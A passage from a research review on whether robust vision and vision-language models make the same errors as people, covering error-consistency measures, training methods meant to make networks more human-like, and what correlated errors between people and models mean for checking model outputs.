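Six of the 20 VLMs, including CLIP, process the picture and the text separately. They shared the most errors with people who had only glimpsed the picture. The other 14 pass the picture and the question through a language model together, and 11 of them shared the most errors with people who had unlimited time. The three exceptions were the least accurate of the 14. This suggests that as models improve, their errors become less like those of people who only glimpsed the picture and more like those of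 people who had time to study it.

Accuracy explains part of this difference, since all six models in the first group were less accurate than all 14 in the second. Kang and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found about equally hard. Nine of the 14 models resembled people with unlimited time more than their shuffled answers did. For most of the six less accurate models, accuracy and difficulty were enough to explain the result.

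How the pre-trained network was used also mattered. One CLIP model matched people who had glimpsed the picture. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which feeds the output of the same CLIP image network into a language model, matched people who knew the question and had time to look. Both systems share the image network, so its pre-training can't explain the difference, but they also differ in ways other than how they use it.

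### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. In the models that Gokce and Schrimpf trained, behavioral agreement rose while neural agreement leveled off, so a plateau in neural agreement is not evidence against a rise in behavioral agreement. The reversals that Linsley and colleagues report concern neurons and informative regions, and neither measure shows whether a model fails on the same images as people.

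In the studies that do measure errors, the range of accuracy matters a great deal, because the upper limit on kappa falls as the gap between the model's accuracy and people's widens. Suppose people are right on 80% of some images. A model that is right on 40% can't score above 0.29. If more pre-training raises the model's accuracy to 70%, the limit rises to 0.74, but if it raises accuracy to 98%, the limit is only 0.15. The same improvement in training could therefore raise kappa on sketches, where models started out behind people, and lower it on images where they were already ahead.

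The limit is especially severe on LAION-C. One large transformer that Li and colleagues tested was 97.2% accurate on the checkerboard images, while the average person scored 53.1%. Kappa between them over all those images could not exceed about 0.06, even if they found the same images difficult. In HumanVQA, kappa between a model at 93.5% and a person at 81% could be at most 0.46. Comparing the model with the majority's answers, as Kang and colleagues did, probably allows a somewhat higher kappa.

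Qian and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalyzed human and model responses to edge drawings. Kappa was low wherever two observers' accuracies were far apart. They suggest that models trained on more data may have looked more human-like in 2021 because their accuracy on difficult images had moved closer to people's.

The readout, the method researchers use to extract an answer from a model, also affects the result. The older experiments combined a network's outputs for 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories. On edge drawings, this made networks overuse certain categories, and a shared bias like this can make their errors look more alike than they are. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, kappa and their own measure gave largely consistent results. The readout may also explain why even ResNet-50 beat people on silhouettes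 in 2026, although people had been more robust than such networks in 2021. The newer study had used other silhouettes to set up its readout.

GPT-5.5 and the vision transformer were both 76.2% accurate on silhouettes, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. Neither can the limit on kappa, which at that accuracy is about 0.89 against an average person. Chance might explain some of the difference, because with only 80 images the confidence interval would probably be about twice as wide as the 0.2 that Klein and colleagues found for 400 trials.

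A more decisive experiment would pre-train one model on increasing amounts of data and, at each stage, compare it with people on images that are equally hard for both. It would need at least the 1,000 trials per observer that Klein and colleagues recommend. Gokce and Schrimpf varied the amount of data but did not match difficulty. Most other studies compared finished models that differed in much more than their pre-training.

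## Why do robustness and human-likeness come apart, and can training bring them together?

A model can be robust without being human-like because many different features solve the same recognition task, and ordinary training favors whichever ones work. Researchers have tried to make networks more like people by training them to use the same parts of an image that people use, imitating how children's vision matures, and adding people's judgments of similarity. Each method improved some measure of robustness and some measure of human-likeness, but the main results don't show whether the networks fail on the same images as people. People also take longer over difficult images, but the evidence for this comes mainly from experiments on people, not from new ways of training.

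### Features that people ignore

The label "golden retriever" does not specify which part of a photograph a network should use, so the network may rely on the grass behind the dog or on a photographer's watermark. It can then stay accurate under any shift that leaves these features intact, but it will fail when they disappear, which may happen on images that people find easy.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* measured how far 84 networks rely on the same parts of an image as people do. For each image, the researchers correlated the network's saliency map (the pixels that most affect its output) with the regions that ClickMe players had marked. They then divided the result by the correlation between two halves of the players (0.66), so a score of 100% would mean that a network matches the players as well as they match each other.

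DenseNet121 had the best score, 38%. More accurate networks scored lower, an early version of the reversal that Linsley and colleagues reported in 2025. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy that can only use small patches of the picture. Half of the networks did no better than the average of all the players' maps, a single fixed map that mostly marks the center of the picture.

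The researchers' remedy, harmonization, adds a term to the loss that penalizes a network for relying on different regions from people:

$$L = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big[z(P_i(g(x)))\big]^{+} - \big[z(P_i(\phi))\big]^{+}\Big\|_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $g(x)$ is the network's saliency map for image $x$, and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, because the players' marks are too imprecise to match pixel by pixel. The function $z$ rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so only regions of above-average importance count. The other terms are the ordinary classification loss and a penalty on large weights.

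Suppose a picture has four regions: the dog's face, its body, the grass and the sky. The human map gives them 8, 4, 0 and 0, which rescaling turns into 1.51, 0.30, 0 and 0. A network that depends mainly on the grass has a map of 2, 2, 6 and 2, which becomes 0, 0, 1.73 and 0. The distance between the two rescaled maps is 2.3. A map of 16, 8, 0 and 0 would be at distance zero from the human map, because rescaling removes differences in overall size.

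The team trained four networks on ImageNet this way. They had human maps for nearly 200,000 images and used only the ordinary loss for the rest. A vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and it also became about 4% more accurate. ResNet-50 and VGG16 improved on both measures, while EfficientNet-B0 agreed much more with people but was hardly more accurate. So networks of this size, at least, can become more accurate and also agree more closely with people. The team did not apply the method to CLIP, which would have been very expensive to train, and they think doing so might require more human maps.

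Some of this gain in agreement is unsurprising, since the score measures nearly the same thing as the loss. A more independent test compared the models' decisions with people's. 199 people had 550 milliseconds to view a picture and decide whether it showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although its training did not target this. An ordinary transformer needed more of the picture.

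Attention weights, which determine how much each patch of the image influences the others, offer another way to measure which regions the transformer uses. Maps based on these weights matched the human maps no better after harmonization (a correlation of 0.38) than without it (0.39). Harmonization evidently changed how the network turns visual information into a decision, without changing its attention.

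In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) examined how harmonization affects adversarial robustness. For each of 283 networks, they searched for the smallest change to an image that altered the network's answer, then correlated that change with the ClickMe map. More accurate networks generally required larger changes (rank correlation 0.70), but the changes fell less on the regions people use (−0.53). A harmonized ResNet-50 withstood changes of size 14.7 on average, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. Successful attacks on harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network did. One such attack distorted a monkey's face and left the background alone.

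The researchers argue that such attacks are less dangerous because people would notice them more easily and might be misled as well. That is plausible, but the correlation measures only where an attack falls, not whether it changes what people see. Each attack search also took only three steps, so a stronger search would probably find smaller changes that work.

Linsley and colleagues report that harmonization also improved how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. None of these experiments measured shape bias or error consistency, and the robustness results cover only adversarial attacks. It is therefore unclear whether a harmonized network classifies blurred images or drawings more accurately, or whether it misclassifies the same ones as people do.

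### Children's visual experience

Another possible explanation is that people get more practice than networks. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. If robustness takes a lifetime of practice, young children should be much less robust than adults.

Each participant did one of three experiments, which used salt-and-pepper noise, a distortion that makes pictures look smeared, or cue-conflict images. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. To keep the children interested, the researchers presented the task as training for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. The children could stop after any block of 20 pictures. The researchers collected 23,474 trials in all.

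The youngest group, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted pictures. But as the distortion increased, their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as adults' did. Much of their difficulty was with a few categories. They recognized only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were almost as good as adults with cars and airplanes. All age groups had a shape bias between 88% and 97%.

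The children also tended to fail on the same noisy images as adults. Error consistency between people of different age groups averaged 0.36 on these images, compared with 0.13 between people and five networks. Some of that gap may come from differences in accuracy, because two of the networks were much less robust than people.

To compare people's visual experience with that of networks, Huber and colleagues estimated how many fixations a person's eyes have made and counted each one as an image. Someone awake for 14 hours a day over 14 years, with three fixations per second, has had about 770 million. The researchers' more careful estimate for 13–15-year-olds was 779 million. SWAG, the most robust network in the comparison, was about as accurate as this age group on moderately and heavily distorted pictures. It was trained on 3.6 billion images, each shown twice, for a total of 7.2 billion,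 or about nine times the estimate for the age group.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a new image. Successive fixations often land on the same scene, and counting one image per second would cut the human total to about a third. But networks often train on the same images many times, so counting only distinct images would lower their totals too. BiT-M, a network trained on only 14 million distinct images, was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, who has seen a similar number if we count one new image every eight seconds.

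The design also favored people somewhat. The researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments, because they didn't want to frustrate the children. Each experiment included just three adults. A count of fixations also leaves out whatever evolution has already built into the visual system.

Even so, the results make it unlikely that people are robust simply because they have seen more images than any network. Huber and colleagues suggest several other explanations, though their study can't distinguish between them. Children see a continuous stream of images from their own viewpoint and can touch what they see. They may be born with useful assumptions about how objects behave. They may also generate extra training data by recombining memories in imagination and dreams.

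### Training that imitates visual development

The order of experience might matter too. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or color, whereas networks usually train on sharp images from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to build a training schedule. At each simulated age of $t$ months, it alters the images in three ways:

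1. It blurs them to match visual acuity $x$ at that age. The width of the blur is $\sigma = \frac{4\,(20/600)\,w}{100\,x}$ for an image $w$ pixels wide. For a 224-pixel image, $\sigma$ is about 9 pixels at a newborn's acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at an adult's 20/20.
2. It splits each image into wave patterns and removes the weak ones, using the threshold $T_t = P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)/\max(t/\lambda,\,1)$. $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and a sensitivity near zero, a newborn's images lose every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.
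3. It mixes the color image with a gray copy, using less gray as color vision matures.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the 1.5 million photographs of EcoSet and tested them on sharp images. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version of the diet chosen for accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A more balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version chosen for shape bias reached 90%, which is within the range that Huber and colleagues found in people. The balanced version also increased shape bias in eight other network designs.

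A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network uses overall shape, so Lu and colleagues also tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which parts of a scene together form the shape of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylized images in 14.3%. A network trained on the strongest version of the diet reached 36.2%, ahead of GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), although newer commercial models may do better.

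The diet also improved robustness. On severe noise, blur and weather effects, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network, and on defects such as JPEG compression it was three to four times as accurate. As blur increased, its accuracy fell at about the same rate as 20 people's did in an earlier experiment. Against the strongest version of a standard adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks did better against some such attacks, but they were usually worse on ordinary degradations and took 4.6 times as long to train.

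These gains are less surprising for blur, which is part of the diet, than for noise and weather effects, which are not. The contrast changes contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. Training with them alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 44% for blur and color together. Lu and colleagues suggest that weak patterns mostly carry texture, while strong ones carry an object's overall structure. Texture would then resemble feature B in the linear example, which carries its information in small differences that are easily lost.

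The effect of the order is less clear. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network trained on the same alterations in random order, its final shape bias was lower. This is good evidence that order affects shape bias, especially because the network trained in the natural order finishes on nearly sharp images, in which texture is available again. But the comparison did not cover robustness.

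### Is it the order or just the blur?

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025) tests how the order of training images affects robustness, using blur alone. On CIFAR-10, the network trains for 13 passes through the data with strong blur, then 27 with weaker blur and 160 with mostly sharp images. After each change, some images keep the earlier levels of blur so that the network doesn't forget what it learned from them. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-18, with the corruption column averaged over CIFAR-10-C.

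| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Strong blur first, then less | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Sharp first, then blurred | 15.0% | 36.0% |

Mixing blurred images in throughout training, which is ordinary augmentation, worked almost as well as the developmental schedule and reduced accuracy on clean images slightly less. The reversed schedule did very badly, but it spent 160 of its 200 passes on strong blur, so it differs from the others in the amount of blur as well as the order. Most of the improvement in robustness therefore seems to come from training on blurred images rather than from the order in which they appear.

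The schedule also had the usual side effects of augmentation. It made the network worse at recognizing images with altered brightness or contrast, much as noise training did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's error on corrupted images by 2.8 points but raised its error on clean ones by 5.0 points. But it combined well with other augmentations. For example, adding it to RandAugment lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 18.8% to 14.6%.

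Raj and colleagues did not compare their models with people. Lu and colleagues did, but only on shape bias and accuracy under blur. Their main results do not include error consistency. This omission matters because networks trained on stylized images also had a high shape bias but did not make human-like errors.

### How concepts relate to each other

Ordinary labels also leave out how categories relate to each other. The standard classification loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label, so mistaking a retriever for a truck can produce the same loss as mistaking it for a Labrador. One vision transformer's internal features placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colors, textures or backgrounds.

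To correct this, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a method called AligNet. Collecting enough human judgments to train a large network would be very expensive, so they trained a "teacher" model to imitate people and used it to generate the rest:

1. Start with SigLIP, the relative of CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers $x$. Fit a transformation $x' = Wx + b$ so that similarities between the new lists reproduce people's odd-one-out choices on the THINGS images, including how uncertain people are. A penalty on $W$ helps preserve the finer distinctions that SigLIP already makes.
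2. Use the teacher to sort ImageNet's training images into clusters. Draw trios with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each trio, have the teacher calculate the probability that each of the three possible pairs belongs together.
4. Fine-tune another pre-trained network, the student, to give the same probabilities.

The loss for the last step is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_s\,\|\,q_s\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta^{*}-\theta\|^2$$

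where $p_s$ and $q_s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for trio $s$, and $B$ is the number of trios in a batch. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta^*$. Suppose the teacher's similarities are 3 for a dog and a wolf, 1 for the dog and a car, and 0 for the wolf and the car. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the student's similarities are 1, 1 and 0, it gives the dog and the wolf only 42%, and training moves them closer together. A plain label would say that the car is the odd one out, but not how confident people would be about it.

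The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on held-out THINGS trios, close to the limit of about 67%. For a broader test, the team collected new judgments from 473 people at three levels of detail. The table shows how often models chose the same image as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of comparison | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
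|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 65.9% |
| Two images from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89.2% |

The students improved most on comparisons between very different categories, where they matched the majority better than a typical person does. This is possible because individual people's choices vary. On comparisons within a category, the student that was already best did not improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better networks had before fine-tuning, so training on language had not been enough to produce the agreement that fine-tuning did.

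The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On comparisons between very different categories, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The students had never trained on response times, so the increase is better evidence of human-likeness than another odd-one-out score would be.

Robustness improved too. Accuracy rose for every student on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, and also rose on four BREEDS tests, where training and test images show different subtypes of the same broad category. When a classifier had only one labeled example per class, fine-tuning helped in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset.

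The gains on BREEDS are partly to be expected, since AligNet moves images from the same broad category closer together and BREEDS tests those categories. Some of the improvement could also come from SigLIP's pre-training, because the students learn from a strong model as well as from human judgments. However, when an AligNet student and an unaligned control model disagreed, every participant agreed with the AligNet student more often than with the control. This supports the claim about human-likeness, but not necessarily the claim about robustness.

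Muttenthaler and colleagues' main results concern judgments of similarity, not recognition errors. A network can correctly group dogs with wolves and still mislabel different blurred images of dogs than people do. The researchers also caution that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not always be desirable.

### Time to look

Another difference is that most image classifiers process every picture in a single pass, while people can keep looking at a difficult one. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* measured how much this helps. Twenty-four people saw rendered objects, some upright and some rotated, and chose between two names for each. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise followed each picture to interrupt further processing. Everyone then saw the same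 pictures again without a time limit.

| Viewing time | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Extra time mattered much more for the rotated objects. With no time limit, people took about two seconds on average. At 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate on rotated objects as the five networks in the study.

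Limiting people's time made them about as inaccurate as the networks, but people and networks made different mistakes. The networks' errors were much more consistent with each other than with people's, and the upper limit on kappa can't explain this, given their similar accuracy. The networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, whereas people recognized it from its overall structure. People had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade's, while the networks could use the pattern on its surface.

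The researchers discuss several reasons people might need the time. The brain may be collecting more evidence, since some information about a picture arrives later than the rest. Signals may also be passing back and forth within the visual system, a process that seems to begin about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears. Eye movements and exchanges with other brain regions take at least 150 milliseconds to begin, so they can't account for the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

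Abbas and Deny also favor feedback within the brain as an explanation. They cite an older finding that the time people take to recognize a rotated object grows in proportion to the angle, whereas a network that makes a single pass takes the same time at any angle. They doubt that augmentation is an easy solution, because it would need very many images of objects in unusual poses.

None of this shows that giving a network more time would make it more human-like. A direct test would be to train two networks on the same images, only one with feedback connections that let it process a picture repeatedly, and compare their errors on objects in unusual poses. As of 2024, the researchers knew of no work that had applied such connections to this problem.

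In the human experiment, the two names appeared with the picture in the unlimited condition, but only after it in the brief conditions. By the unlimited condition, people had also already glimpsed each picture once. Some of the improvement in that condition may therefore come from knowing what to look for, although this doesn't affect the comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

Knowing the options may also have helped vision-language models, which received the names along with the picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly identified 97.7% of the rotated objects, almost matching people with unlimited time. GPT-4o identified 84.8%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 62.5%, so receiving the names did not guarantee high accuracy. The researchers suggest that such models might check each name against the picture, as people can, or that Gemini's training data were different. These models date from 2024,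 and the analysis of error consistency did not include them.

### What a human-like network would explain

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue that even if one of these methods produced a network that made the same mistakes as people, that would not be enough for a good scientific model of human vision. They distinguish between predicting what people do, ideally image by image, and explaining why they do it. A network with millions of connections may predict well without helping anyone understand the process. They call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognize objects at a glance.

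Their review predates AligNet and the developmental diet, but the distinction helps in judging both. Harmonization and AligNet train networks to reproduce human data, so a close match on the same kind of data mainly shows that a network can learn it. It is weak evidence of how people come to use those regions or make those judgments. Tests that the training did not target, such as quick decisions about animals and response times, are more informative.

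The developmental diet comes closer to an explanation because it proposes a cause. Lu and colleagues chose one version for its high shape bias, so its resemblance to people is not entirely independent of human results. But they then used the same settings on other datasets and network designs, and the diet also leads to a prediction that researchers could test on people. Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognizing how the parts of an object fit together, even after surgery. If early contrast sensitivity matters more than early blur, as it did in the networks, missing the period of low contrast sensitivity should contribute more to this problem than missing the period of blurred vision. The two effects would be hard to separate, because a child who misses one period has usually missed the other.

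## Does it matter for safety whether a robust model fails as people do?

It depends on how people use the model. People decide where to trust a system by extrapolating from what they have seen it do, so they can easily misuse a model that fails in unexpected places. But when a person and a model check each other's work, they catch more errors if they fail on different inputs. Most of the evidence comes from language models that answer questions, not from image classifiers.

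### How people judge where a model will succeed

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these extrapolations with a survey that collected 18,972 responses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law and reasoning puzzles, and the survey named no real model. Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change them.

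A more capable model can do worse in use if people misjudge where it will succeed. Suppose model A can only do arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user might trust A only with arithmetic, where it is always right, but trust B with all three subjects after seeing it solve a multivariable problem. If the user's questions are split evenly among the three, B will get a third of them wrong.

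To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,y+\alpha(1-y)\,\big]}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and $b$ is the probability that people would assign to a correct answer, which BERT estimates from the survey. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. With $\alpha = 1$, the model is worth using whenever $b$ is at least 50%, and with $\alpha = 99$, only when $b$ is at least 99%. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 had the worst (0.379).

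This reversal is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on what people expected for the questions the model got wrong. They would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, with only one or two points between them. The score also divides by the number of wrong answers, so making fewer of them doesn't improve GPT-4's score. The result suggests that people find a stronger model's failures slightly harder to anticipate, but not that using it would cause more harm in total. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people's expectations have probably changed since then.

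Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such misjudgments because they expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for AI too. ChatGPT solved 82% of the study's 414 school mathematics problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that are hard for people.

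In another experiment, participants could delegate problems to a person or to an AI. People were better at one set of problems (78% versus 66%), and the AI was better at the other (66% versus 23%). After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

One remedy is to make the errors easier to understand. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) proposed training image classifiers so that their mistakes match what users expect, and reported comparable accuracy. But understandable errors can also lead people to trust a model more than they should. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. When the answers were mistakes that a reasonable person might make, 49% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot,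 compared with 39% when the answers were equally useless but stranger. This chatbot was usually helpful, so the strange errors made people too skeptical. If the chatbot were bad, reasonable-looking errors would make that harder to notice.

Strange errors are sometimes predictable, however. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) found that people could often tell which label a network had given to an adversarial image when they chose between that label and alternatives. Someone deciding where to use a network has a harder task, because they need to predict which images it will get wrong.

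### Humanity's First Exam

Recent models still fail where people wouldn't expect them to. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

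Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. For example, reducing one Gemini model's reasoning effort lowered its consistency by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

The failures were also hard to predict. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Those three successes gave little reason to expect a failure on the fourth.

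How hard a task is for people was also a poor guide to whether models would get it right. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A user who judged the models by human difficulty would therefore trust them too little on logical deduction and too much on counting and reading text.

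These results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had already gotten wrong. This selection may also explain part of the reversal in difficulty. Where models are strong, the question writers probably needed trickier questions to make one fail, and people may have found those harder too. People also make mistakes on questions that are "easy for people." Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

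### Two reviewers

The case for different errors rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose two reviewers look for mislabeled images, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss the same image 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If they always miss the same images, the second reviewer adds nothing, and 10% still get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

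$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. For the two reviewers, the formula gives $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so both miss 3.7% at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. When the miss rates are equal, $\rho$ equals error consistency. If a model's error consistency with a person is as high as another person's, the model is therefore no more useful to that person as a second reviewer than an equally accurate human. A few commercial models have reached this level of error consistency on one small set of silhouettes.

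*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 145 people and five convolutional networks, which classified noisy photographs into 16 categories. The estimated correlation between two observers' underlying confidence in the labels was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network. Combining a person with a network could therefore work better than combining two people or two networks, sometimes even when the network was less accurate than the person.

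This advantage appeared only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. If one is much more accurate, the other's independent answers mostly add noise. All five networks are old, so a person may add less to a current model that is far more accurate on such images.

### Models that fail together

In practice, the second reviewer is increasingly another model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined whether models are different enough for this to work. They extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the probabilities that models give to each answer. Observed agreement on a question becomes $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$, where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. If both models put 90% on one option and 10% on another,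 their agreement is 0.82, but it falls to 0.18 if one of them swaps the two probabilities. Like kappa, the final score corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. But their evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

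*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement may come from flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors, and it lists flawed questions as one possible cause.

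Adding more models doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of $k$ models is worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, so a panel of all nine was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Some questions being hard for all the models explained little of the gap between the two panels. However, an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, often about ambiguous sentences, so some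 of the errors the models shared may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. How often at least one model is right also depends on the answer format. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that for almost every multiple-choice science question, at least one of 67 models answered correctly. With that many models, at least one is likely to guess the right option. When the same questions required written answers, there were some that no model answered correctly.

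Choosing a reviewer from a different model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read each model's internal activity to compare how pairs of models judged the same claims. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The reviewer formula shows why the effect is small. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the same drop in correlation reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one reviewer's miss rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would instead reduce them to 2.9%.

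Models also seem to share failures on tasks that people find easy. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. A person would probably be better than a second model at catching a model's errors on such tasks, even if that person makes more mistakes overall.

### Three reasons to want human-like errors

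People who want a model to be "human-like" may have different aims, and each aim calls for a different pattern of errors. If the aim is predictability, the model should fail where its users expect it to. Human-like errors help because people expect AI to struggle with the same things they find difficult, but errors that follow a simple rule users can learn would also work. For example, a classifier that fails on every image taken at night and on no others would be very easy to use safely, even though people don't fail that way.

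For complementary checking, a model should be accurate and share as few errors as possible with its checker. High error consistency with people is therefore a disadvantage when the checker is a person. When the checker is another model, resemblance to people helps only if it makes the two models less alike.

Only the scientific goal of modeling human vision requires a model to make the same mistakes as people on the same images, including those a better system would avoid. Steyvers and colleagues point out that copying people's mistakes conflicts with the independence that makes a model useful as an adviser. A safety engineer has no reason to want a model to do as badly as people on LAION-C's checkerboard images.

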